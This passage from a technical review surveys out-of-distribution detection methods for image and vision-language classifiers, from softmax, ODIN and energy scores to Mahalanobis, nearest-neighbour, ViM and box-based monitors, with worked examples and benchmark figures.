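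In the proof, an input moves away from the origin in a straight line. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the line eventually enters one and never leaves it. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. If one logit rises faster than all the others, its lead grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 100%.

For example, if a network's two classes have equal logits at some point on the line, and the gap between the logits then grows by 0.1 per unit of distance, the top probability is 73% after 10 units and 99.995% after 100. The result holds for almost every direction if no two classes have identical weights in the region. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break this condition.

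Dividing the logits by a constant before softmax doesn't help, because inputs even further from the training data can still get high confidence. Radial basis function networks, which add up bumps centred on training examples, avoid this fault by giving all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. The theorem therefore can't fully explain why an image classifier is confident about an ordinary photograph of something unknown. The next methods address causes that do affect such photographs.

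### ODIN: temperature and a small change to the input

The largest softmax probability depends mainly on the gap between the top logit and the runner-up. This lowers the scores of known images from classes that resemble each other. Suppose a ten-class network is given a photograph of a dog and outputs logits of 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for each of the other eight classes. Its top probability is 0.88. An image from an unknown class, with logits of 8 for dog and 3 for everything else, gets 0.94, so the detector ranks it as more likely to belong to a known class than the photograph of the dog.

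ODIN, the method that Liang and colleagues introduced in 2017, first divides the logits by a temperature T:

S(x; T) = max_i exp(f_i(x)/T) ÷ Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

Here f_i(x) is the logit of class i. When T is large, all the exponentials are close to 1, and the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others. This gap is 9.1 for the dog and 5 for the unknown image. At T = 1,000, the dog scores 0.1008 and the unknown image scores 0.1005, a tiny difference that still ranks them correctly.

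The second step changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T))

The gradient ∇ shows how each pixel affects the score, and ε, at most 0.004, sets the size of the change. An adversarial attack uses the same calculation to lower the probability of the correct class. For a small ε, the logarithm of the score rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for known images, so the scores of those images rise more.

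With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on crops of photographs from another dataset. With a Wide ResNet, FPR95 on the same test fell from 38.9% to 23.4%. Unknown classes similar to the training classes were much harder to detect. When Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as unknowns, ODIN reduced FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

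Liang and colleagues also chose T and ε separately for each test, using 1,000 images from the same collection as that test's unknown images. A developer who doesn't know which unknown classes will appear has no such images. They report that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant, but *Generalized ODIN* (2020) treats the dependence on such images as a fault and selects ε without them.

### Outlier exposure: training on examples of something else

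An ordinary classifier never learns what to do with an image outside its classes, because every training image belongs to one of them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a large set of unrelated examples to training. For a classifier with K classes, the loss becomes

average of −log p_y(x) over known examples + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′) over outliers

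The first term falls as the probability of the correct class y rises. The second is smallest when all K classes have the same probability. With ten classes, an outlier adds 2.30 to the second average if its probabilities are equal, and 4.15 if one class has 91% and the others have 1% each. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

The researchers took the outliers for CIFAR from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, and removed the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. For text, they used sentences from Wikipedia. They then trained existing networks for a few more passes through the data and again used the largest softmax probability as the score.

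AUROC, averaged over several kinds of unknown input, rose from 0.89 to 0.98 for CIFAR-10, from 0.73 to 0.88 for CIFAR-100 and from 0.83 to 0.98 for newsgroup subjects. A classifier of house numbers trained with natural photographs as outliers could also detect emojis, so the benefit extends beyond the kinds of outlier used in training. FPR95 for CIFAR-10 fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, but these figures are not comparable with those for ODIN because Hendrycks and colleagues count unknown inputs as positive.

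The choice of outliers matters. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Hein and colleagues, who developed a similar loss at the same time, used noise images but found that the network remained overconfident on images very close to them. At each step, they therefore searched near each noise image for the version that gave the highest confidence and trained on that. Using real pictures avoids this search, but a broad collection from the web probably includes things much like the test unknowns, which makes those unknowns less novel than the term implies. Outlier exposure can also reduce accuracy on the known classes.

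### Maximum logit and energy: keeping the size of the logits

Suppose a classifier with three classes produces logits of (4, 1, 0) for one image and (14, 11, 10) for another. The top softmax probability is about 0.94 for both, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the second list is the first with 10 added to each number. If familiar images tend to have larger logits, softmax discards evidence that the second image is more likely to be familiar.

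Two scores keep it:

maximum logit: S(x) = max_k f_k(x)

energy score: S(x) = log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

The maximum logits are 4 and 14, and the energy scores are about 4.07 and 14.07. The energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K for K classes, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes. The physical term "free energy" refers to the negative of the energy score, so familiar images have low energy.

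Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the maximum logit as the score for classifiers with many similar classes. ImageNet, for example, includes many breeds of dog. If an image gives five breeds logits of 12 and the other 995 classes logits of 0, its top probability is only 0.20, although it clearly shows a dog. An unknown image with one logit of 9 and 999 of 0 has a top probability of 0.89. The maximum logit correctly ranks the dog higher, at 12 compared with 9 for the unknown image.

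On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, the change made almost no difference, with an AUROC of 0.902 against 0.901. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, the average AUROC over five tests rose from 0.76 to 0.86. But three of those tests used synthetic images, and the largest gain, from 0.72 to 0.98, was on computer-generated blobs. On photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64.

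The maximum logit also works when an image can have several labels, such as "dog" and "sofa". Softmax probabilities sum to one, so these labels have to split the total, and using softmax reduced AUROC by 19.6 percentage points on one such dataset.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, explain the fault in the softmax score with an identity:

log(top probability) = maximum logit − energy score

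Both terms on the right tend to be higher for known images, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference between known and unknown images. In one example, a CIFAR-10 network gave a top probability of 1.00 to a photograph from a known class and 0.99 to an image of a house number, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

Over six tests with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the tests, textures and house numbers. The energy score improved the ranking more near the threshold than overall.

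Liu and colleagues also argue that the energy score is aligned with the density of the training data, the quantity Bishop had proposed to estimate in 1994. The argument is incomplete because the training loss does not fix the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit of an image changes neither the softmax output nor the loss. Trained networks do usually give familiar images larger logits, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. The energy score also doesn't repair the fault that Hein and colleagues proved. If the largest logit keeps rising as an input moves away from the data, the energy score rises with it.

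Extra training can improve the energy score, as it can the softmax score. Liu and colleagues added a training penalty for known images whose energy score is below one margin and for outliers whose score is above another. This reduced FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure with the same outliers. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 47.6% with the penalty and 58.1% with outlier exposure.

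Researchers are still adjusting these scores. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) found that some logits besides the largest also help detect out-of-distribution inputs, and that the useful ones vary by network. Combining them with the maximum logit reduced FPR95 on ImageNet by 6.73%.

### Changing the activations before scoring

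The activations here are the features that the network combines into logits, not the class scores that OpenMax uses. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found that unknown images often produce a few very large activations, which can raise a logit on their own. ReAct caps every activation at a limit c:

h̄_j = min(h_j, c)

Suppose a logit is the sum of ten activations. A known image has ten activations of 0.8, so its logit is 8. An unknown image has nine activations of 0.2 and one of 7, so its logit is 8.8. Clipping each activation at c = 1 leaves the known image's logit at 8 and lowers the unknown image's logit to 2.8.

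Sun and colleagues set the limit c at the 90th percentile of activations on known images. They chose that percentile using random noise as the unknowns, so they needed no images from the test collections. With an ImageNet classifier, ReAct reduced the energy score's average FPR95 across four collections of unknown photographs from 58.4% to 31.4%. Classification accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this loss by using the original activations to classify the images it accepts. Setting c too low can make detection worse than using no limit. At the 65th percentile, FPR95 was 74.6%.

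*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduced ASH, which sets the lowest activations of each image to zero, up to 90% of them. One version, ASH-S, then multiplies the rest by exp(r), where r is the sum of all the original activations divided by the sum of those that remain. On the same four collections, ASH-S had an FPR95 of 22.8%. Removing the low activations without multiplying the rest gave 50.3%, so most of the gain came from the multiplication.

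Djurisic and colleagues had no explanation for this, but *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed one. If an image's strongest activations make up half of the total, r is 2 and the multiplier, exp(r), is 7.4. If they make up four fifths, r is 1.25 and the multiplier is 3.5. Xu and colleagues found that the strongest activations usually make up a smaller share of the total in known images, which therefore get larger multipliers. Removing activations counteracts this, so their method, SCALE, keeps all the activations and multiplies them all by exp(r). They state that this never changes the predicted class, but that is strictly true only if the last layer adds the same constant to every class's logit.

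In *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on the same tests. The table gives the average FPR95 over four collections of unknown images for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-10.

| Score | Year | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest softmax probability | 2016 | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| ODIN | 2017 | 56.5% | 29.0% |
| Energy | 2020 | 57.5% | 35.5% |
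| ReAct | 2021 | 30.8% | 29.8% |
| ASH | 2022 | 22.8% | 21.0% |
| SCALE | 2023 | 21.9% | 21.1% |
| Catalyst with ReAct | 2026 | 17.0% | 13.2% |

Catalyst is meant to recover information that many image networks lose when they compute a map of each feature across the picture and keep only its average. It caps the average, standard deviation or maximum of each map, adds up the results over all features and multiplies the score by the total. The maximum worked best on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the average did slightly better than the other two, but the network already keeps the average, so the gain from using it can't come from recovered information.

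Most of the unknowns in these tests are far from the known classes. When Hassan and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the unknowns for a CIFAR-10 network, Catalyst was only marginally better than SCALE. *OpenHAIV* (Xiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in remote-sensing images with 94 known classes. ODIN raised the AUROC of the softmax score from 0.94 to 0.96 on far unknowns but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.87 on near ones. With a shift to aerial images, the AUROCs of both scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.57.

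### Networks with negative activations

The explanation for SCALE assumes that the average activation, relative to its spread, is higher for known images than for unknown ones. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this on four standard combinations of network and data and found the reverse in three. In those three, removing low activations separated known from unknown images better than multiplying did, over a wide range of settings.

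A second problem is that r relies on activations being non-negative. ReLU guarantees this, so r is always at least 1, but many recent networks, including ConvNeXt and vision transformers, allow negative activations. The total can then be close to zero or negative, and r no longer measures how concentrated the activations are.

Guglielmo and Masana's own method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), does not use r. It sorts the activations of each of many known images from largest to smallest, then averages the values at each rank across images. For a new image, it replaces each activation with the average for its rank. Every image ends up with the same set of values, so only the order of its features can affect the score. RAS has no setting to tune, whereas the methods they compared it with were run at their best settings. The table gives AUROC, averaged over near and far unknowns.

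| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| ReAct | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ASH-S | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| SCALE | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| RAS | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

ASH-S and SCALE are the best methods on ResNet-50, the network used in much of the earlier ImageNet work. But a method chosen for its ResNet-50 results can fail on another network. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, ASH-S has an AUROC of 0.23, so it usually ranks unknown images as more familiar than known ones. RAS is less accurate than SCALE on ResNet-50, but its AUROC never falls below 0.81.

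### Vision-language models

CLIP turns an image and a piece of text into vectors and measures how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them. A user can make a classifier by typing in class names, with no further training. Maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the softmax score to these similarities:

S(x) = max_k exp(z_k/τ) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

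Here z_k is the similarity between the image and the name of class k, and τ is a temperature. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that MCM generally separates known from unknown better than the largest similarity alone, because the sum in the denominator uses the similarities to all the class names. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary classifiers. One likely reason is that CLIP's similarities are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so their overall size can't vary as much as that of ordinary logits, and softmax discards less information.

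MCM still divides all the probability among the class names. Suppose these are "dog" and "cat", and a photograph of a teapot has similarities of 0.20 and 0.17 to them. With τ = 0.01, "dog" gets a probability of 0.95. NegLabel (2024) adds many negative labels, which are words unlike any of the class names, and scores the image by the share of the total probability that goes to the class names. If "kettle" is a negative label and has a similarity of 0.28 to the photograph, that share falls to 0.0004.

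Negative labels probably help less with near unknowns. NegLabel selects words that are far in meaning from the class names, so it may leave out "fox" when "dog" is a class. A photograph of a fox could then match "dog" better than any negative label.

The teapot is unknown only in the sense that Miyai and colleagues describe, because the user left its name off the list but CLIP's training data almost certainly included captioned pictures of teapots. A disease first described after CLIP was trained is absent from both the list and the training data. NegLabel rejects the teapot because CLIP associates such pictures with words like "kettle", but CLIP may have no comparable association for the new disease. Tests that use photographs of common objects as unknowns therefore measure how well a detector rejects familiar objects whose names are missing from the list, and a high score is weak evidence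 that it would reject the disease.

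## Distances in feature space, from 2018

The softmax and energy scores depend only on the logits, which carry less information than the features they are computed from. Distance methods use the features themselves. Training tends to gather images of one class together in feature space, and these methods assume that images from unknown classes will land far from all the training images. The assumption can fail for near unknowns, whose features may lie among those of a known class. OpenMax had already measured distances between lists of class scores in 2016. Later methods describe the part of feature space that training images occupy with ellipsoids, stored examples, a flat subspace or boxes.

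### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, score an image by its distance from the nearest class mean, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. They first average the feature vectors h(x) of each class's training images to get a class mean μ_c. They then subtract the relevant class mean from every training vector and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all these differences. It records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. The score of a new image is minus its smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to any class mean:

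M(x) = −min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Suppose a class has its mean at (0,0) and two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (3,0) and (0,3) are both 3 units from the mean in ordinary distance. Mahalanobis distance divides each deviation by its feature's standard deviation, 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the points are 1.5 and 6 away. Their scores are the negative squares of these distances, −2.25 and −36.

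Sharing one covariance matrix Σ between all classes makes it possible to calculate the distance even when classes are small. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and no ImageNet class has that many training images, so a covariance matrix for a single class would have no inverse.

Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the features of a softmax classifier might be normally distributed. If every class follows a normal distribution with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the form that softmax produces. But other distributions lead to the same form, so the features need not be normal. Assigning each image to its nearest class mean was about as accurate as softmax, which shows only that the means are well separated, not that the features are normal.

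The full method has two more steps. Like ODIN, it changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score. It also computes a score M_ℓ at several depths in the network and adds them with weights α_ℓ:

S(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x)

A logistic regression chooses the weights by learning to separate known from unknown images.

Without these steps, the method did worse than ODIN in one of the main tests. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unknowns, FPR95 was 13.5% for ODIN and 45.5% for Mahalanobis distance on the last features alone. The pixel change reduced the Mahalanobis figure to 7.7%, and adding the other layers reduced it to 3.6%.

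But both steps need tuning on unknown inputs. For their headline results, Lee and colleagues tuned them, as with ODIN, on images from the same collection as the test unknowns, using 1,000 of these and 1,000 known images. When they instead tuned on adversarial versions of known images, FPR95 on house numbers rose from 8.1% to 58.1% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The distance score still beat ODIN, which had an FPR95 of 87.8% under the same tuning.

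Combining layers can also make detection worse. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports an average AUROC of 0.56 for BiT, a variant of ResNet trained on ImageNet, when lower layers were included, compared with 0.87 for the last features alone. Later work mostly uses only the last features, which leaves nothing to tune.

A developer can add a new class without retraining the network by computing the class's mean from a few labelled examples and updating Σ. In tests that added classes one at a time, Lee and colleagues found that this worked better than retraining the softmax layer with a small store of old examples.

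### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction of feature space, including directions unrelated to class. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined a network with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknowns. Known and unknown images differed clearly in their distance from the class means only in the 120 directions in which the features varied most, and were about equally far from the means in the other directions.

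Suppose one direction carries information about class and 99 do not. For a typical image, the 99 directions contribute about 99 to the squared distance, with a standard deviation of 14. An unknown image that lies 4 standard deviations from the mean in the informative direction adds 16, compared with about 1 for a known image. The difference of 15 is about one standard deviation of the contribution from the other 99 directions, so it is hard to detect in the total.

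Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the squared distance MD₀ to a single normal distribution fitted to all the training images, regardless of class:

S(x) = −min_c (MD_c(x) − MD₀(x))

Here MD_c is the squared distance to class c. In a direction without class information, the distribution within a class is nearly the same as the overall one, so the two distances cancel. In an informative direction the overall distribution is wider, so the subtraction removes only part of the deviation.

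| AUROC, networks trained from scratch | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Largest softmax probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 known, CIFAR-10 unknown | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 unknown | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Genomic sequences | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The correction improves the distance, but on the two image tests the result is barely better than the softmax baseline. It helps more with pretrained features that have not been fine-tuned on the known classes. With a vision transformer that had not been fine-tuned, it raised AUROC on the first test from 0.67 to 0.80. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 0.94 and the relative distance 0.93. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions, leaving little to correct.

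Other work supports both parts of this account. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), plain Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of only 0.69 across four near-unknown tests, and adjusting the covariance raised it to 0.80. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) score an image by how much it would increase the diversity of the training features. Their score can also subtract a term for the whole dataset, but they made this optional because it did not always help.

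### Nearest-neighbour distance

Both Mahalanobis scores treat each class as a single ellipsoidal cloud. If the training images of a class gather around −5 and 5 on some feature, the class mean is 0. An image at 0 then looks perfectly typical on that feature, although it is about 5 units from the nearest training image. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), Sun, Ming and colleagues applied a statistical test to the feature vectors of each class and found that no class was normally distributed.

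They therefore compare a new image with the training images themselves. They divide every feature vector by its length, z = h/‖h‖, and measure the distance from the new vector to its k-th nearest training vector z_(k):

S(x) = −‖z − z_(k)‖

With k = 1, a single mislabelled training image would make every input near it look familiar. With a larger k, an input must have several training images nearby to look familiar. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

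When feature vectors were not divided by their length, FPR95 on ImageNet was 61 percentage points higher. Known images had longer feature vectors than unknown ones in this network, so even two similar known images could be far apart.

With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour distance had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance was better on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) but much worse on photographs of places (83.5% against 47.8%).

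On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance performed poorly, with an FPR95 of 87.4%, compared with 54.7% for nearest-neighbour distance and 58.4% for the energy score. The energy score had a slightly higher AUROC than nearest-neighbour distance (0.86 against 0.84). A different training method, which explicitly draws images of the same class together in feature space, lowered the nearest-neighbour FPR95 to 38.5%. How well a distance works therefore depends heavily on how the network learned its features.

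Sun and colleagues also prove that their rule makes the same decisions as a Bayes classifier that estimates the density of known data from the same neighbours. The proof assumes that unknown images are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense regions of known data, which does not hold for near unknowns.

The method has to store the training vectors. For ImageNet these take around 10 gigabytes, at four bytes per number, while the class means and covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis score need about 25 megabytes. In practice a sample is enough. With a random 1% of the training images and k reduced to 10, FPR95 was 54.3%, slightly better than with all the images.

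### ViM: adding the logits back

A distance in feature space is computed without the weights that the network uses to choose a class, so it can reflect differences between images that do not affect the logits. Suppose a network has two features but computes its logits only from the first. If all known images lie near 0 on the second feature, an image at (5,4) is unusual, but it has the same logits as a known image at (5,0), so no score based on logits alone can separate them.

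ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines the two kinds of evidence. Wang and colleagues first shift the origin of feature space so that the logits have no constant term. They then find the principal subspace, spanned by the directions in which the training features extend furthest. For a network with 2,048 features, they keep 1,000 directions. The residual r(x) is the length of the part of a feature vector outside this subspace. In the example, it is 4 for the unusual image and 0 for the known one.

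ViM multiplies the residual by a constant α, treats the result as the logit of an additional class and applies softmax. An image with a high probability for this class is unfamiliar. With the sign reversed so that high means familiar, the ranking is the same as that of

S(x) = log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) − α r(x)

which is the energy score minus the scaled residual. The constant α is the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual, so that neither term swamps the other. It needs no unknown images.

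The table compares ViM with its two components and with Mahalanobis distance. The known classes come from ImageNet. The averages are taken over four sets of unknown images, including textures and iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals.

| AUROC | BiT, textures | BiT, iNaturalist | BiT, average | ViT-B/16, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Residual alone | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
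| Mahalanobis | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| ViM | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Energy does better than the residual on iNaturalist and much worse on textures, and ViM beats both components on each. ViM's gain over energy is smallest on iNaturalist, where the residuals are smallest, and ReAct does better than ViM there, with 0.91. With the vision transformer, ViM and Mahalanobis distance perform almost equally well. That network was first trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection, and Wang and colleagues note that its training covered a far wider range of subjects than BiT's.

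### Mahalanobis++: normalising the features

A more accurate classifier does not necessarily have features that suit Mahalanobis distance. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two transformers using NINCO as the unknowns. A SwinV2 network with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet had an FPR95 of 58.2%, while a vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 31.3%.

They trace the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If many features follow a normal distribution, these lengths should hardly vary. A vector of 1,000 independent N(0,1) features, for instance, has an average length of 31.6 with a standard deviation of only 0.7. In the SwinV2 network, the lengths varied far more than the fitted distributions predicted, both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors got small Mahalanobis distances whether they were known or unknown, so the detector accepted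 them. This also explains the method's failure on plain black or single-colour images, which often activate a network only weakly and so produce short vectors.

Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before computing anything else:

ĥ(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖

The class means, covariance matrix and distances then all use ĥ. For instance, the vectors (6,8) and (0.6,0.8) both become (0.6,0.8), so only a vector's direction affects the distances.

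Normalisation made the variances of individual classes more alike, as a shared covariance requires. A measure of their departure from the shared variances fell from 0.26 to 0.12 in the SwinV2 network and stayed at 0.05 in the vision transformer, which already fitted the assumption. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks and report consistent improvements over the usual Mahalanobis scores. A large ConvNeXtV2 network had an FPR95 of 18.4% on NINCO, the lowest reported until then.

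Their finding helps explain why published results for Mahalanobis distance differ so much. On iNaturalist, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 17.6% with a ViT-B/16 network fine-tuned on ImageNet, while Wang and colleagues measured 2.1% with another ViT-B/16. Results for this method are hard to interpret without knowing the exact network and how it was trained.

### Activation patterns and boxes

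Researchers in runtime verification, the field that checks software while it runs, built monitors on a similar idea. In 2019 Cheng and colleagues recorded which neurons in a late layer were active for each training image. If three neurons have values of 2.1, 0 and 0.4, the pattern is 1, 0, 1. Their monitor stores the patterns for each class. It raises an alarm when a new image's pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class by more than a chosen number of neurons. The patterns are compact, but they record both 0.1 and 100 as 1.

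In *Outside the Box* (2020), Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling divide the training images of each class into clusters and record the lowest and highest value of every monitored neuron in each cluster. These ranges form a box for each cluster, and the monitor accepts a new image if its neuron values fall inside any box of the predicted class.

The clusters make the boxes tighter. If the training images of a class lie along the diagonal from (0,0) to (10,10), a single box around them also contains (0,10), which is far from all of them. Two boxes exclude that point if one covers values from 0 to 5 on both neurons and the other covers values from 5 to 10.

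The strict rule can raise many false alarms when the monitor covers many neurons. With 1,000 training images in a cluster, a new image from the same distribution has about a 0.2% chance of falling outside the range of any given neuron. If 512 neurons varied independently, 64% of known images would fall outside at least one range. Real neurons are correlated, so the true figure would be lower. The yes-or-no rule also gives the operator no threshold to adjust. A later active monitor provides one by measuring distance from a box relative to the box's size.

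Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, count the violations instead. For an image with predicted class k, their score is

A(x) = min over clusters c of class k of (number of monitored values outside the ranges of c)

A high score means the image is unfamiliar. A known image with 3 of its 512 values outside the box's ranges scores 3, and a threshold of 10 would accept it. A value just outside its range counts as much as one far outside it.

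Yahiaoui and colleagues also extend the boxes to the convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns at each position in an image. Monitoring every position would make the boxes sensitive to where an object is, so for each kind of pattern they record only the share of positions where it is active and its lowest and highest values. They form the clusters from the shares alone, because clustering becomes unreliable with too many measurements, and then build the boxes from all three values. They report robust separation of known from unknown images on standard benchmarks.

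Boxes require only two numbers for each monitored value in each cluster, which takes far less memory than storing the training vectors. They are also easy to update, since a newly labelled image widens only the ranges its values fall outside.

### Features of current pretrained models

Pretrained networks can now provide useful features for classes they were never trained to recognize. A developer can collect a few reference photographs of each class and use a new image's distance from them in feature space to classify or reject the image.

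In *Which Dwarf Is This?*, Kargın (2026) tested this on 1,691 photographs of 306 bronze dwarf statues in Wrocław, Poland, many of which belong to series in one style. The system took each photograph in turn as the query and named the statue in the most similar of the other photographs. Similarity was measured by the cosine of the angle between feature vectors, which gives the same ranking as the distance between normalised vectors. To simulate an unknown statue, Kargın removed all the other photographs of the query's statue. None of the networks was trained on the statues.

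DINOv3, which was trained on images without labels, was the best of four networks at rejecting unknown statues. It identified the right statue for 94.4% of the queries. But at the threshold that accepted 90% of known statues, it also accepted 21.6% of unknown ones.

The table gives the share of unknown statues accepted at that threshold for three scores. The margin is the similarity to the best-matching statue minus the similarity to the second-best.

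| Network | Most similar photograph | Margin | Fifth most similar photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3 | 21.6% | 7.7% | 84.0% |
| DINOv2 | 38.3% | 19.6% | 82.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 43.8% | 27.7% | 83.1% |
| CLIP | 67.4% | 59.1% | 87.0% |

The margin helps because an unknown statue often resembles several known ones about equally. If its two highest similarities are 0.80 and 0.79, 0.80 looks convincing alone, but the margin is only 0.01. The margin would be less useful for an unknown statue that closely resembles just one known statue. It also penalises known statues that have a near-twin in the collection.

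The last column shows that nearest-neighbour distance needs at least k examples of each class. The median statue had four photographs, so the fifth most similar photograph usually showed a different statue, even when the query's statue was known.

Even 7.7% is probably optimistic for a tourist with a phone. The system accepts 90% of known statues but names some of them wrongly. Two photographers took 67.4% of the photographs, so the reference set often contains pictures by the same person as the query. When Kargın removed those pictures for DINOv2, the AUROC of the plain similarity score fell from 0.90 to 0.80. Part of that fall may be due to having fewer reference photographs, which caused most of the accompanying loss in classification accuracy.

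## Proofs, benchmarks and criticism of passive detectors, 2018 to 2026

Test results support the scores in the last two sections, but they don't guarantee performance on unknown classes outside those tests. Several research groups have worked out what can be guaranteed about a detector when nobody has labelled any unknowns. Others have examined the tests and found that some widely used test sets of unknowns contain many images of known classes.

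### Limiting false acceptances with unlabelled data

In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) found a way to limit the false-acceptance rate without labelled unknowns. Their method needs a dataset that contains only known classes and an unlabelled mixture in which a share α of the inputs comes from unknown classes. In their example, scientists classifying insects from freshwater samples have labelled specimens of the species they study and can estimate what share of a new sample belongs to other species.

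At any threshold, the share of the mixture that a detector accepts is a weighted average of its acceptance rates for known and unknown inputs:

A_mixture = (1 − α) A_known + α A_unknown

The developer can measure A_mixture and A_known, and solve for the false-acceptance rate:

A_unknown = (A_mixture − (1 − α) A_known) ÷ α

Suppose α, the fraction of unknowns in the mixture, is 10%, and a threshold accepts 90% of the clean data and 81.5% of the mixture. Of every 1,000 inputs in the mixture, 900 are known, and the detector accepts about 810 of them. It accepts 815 in total, so about 5 of the 100 unknowns are accepted, a false-acceptance rate of about 5%. The algorithm chooses the threshold that accepts the most inputs while keeping this estimated rate at or below a limit q.

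The estimate is sensitive to sampling error. If the developer had measured 82.5% instead of 81.5%, the estimate would be 15%. Dividing by α multiplies an error in A_mixture by 10 in this case, and by 100 if only 1% of inputs are unknown. The guarantee therefore needs a lot of data. With n examples in each dataset, the false-acceptance rate is at most q + ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

n > ½ ln(2 ÷ (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

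For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 315,000 examples when α is 10%, and 35 million when α is 1%.

In practice, datasets smaller than the theorem requires often suffice. Liu and colleagues ran simulations with a target of rejecting 98% of the unknowns. With 1% unknowns and 100 examples in each dataset, the threshold rejected only 71% of them on average. With 10% unknowns and 10,000 examples, it rejected 97.5%. In that second setting, 95 of 100 runs achieved a rate that the theorem would require about 862,000 examples to guarantee.

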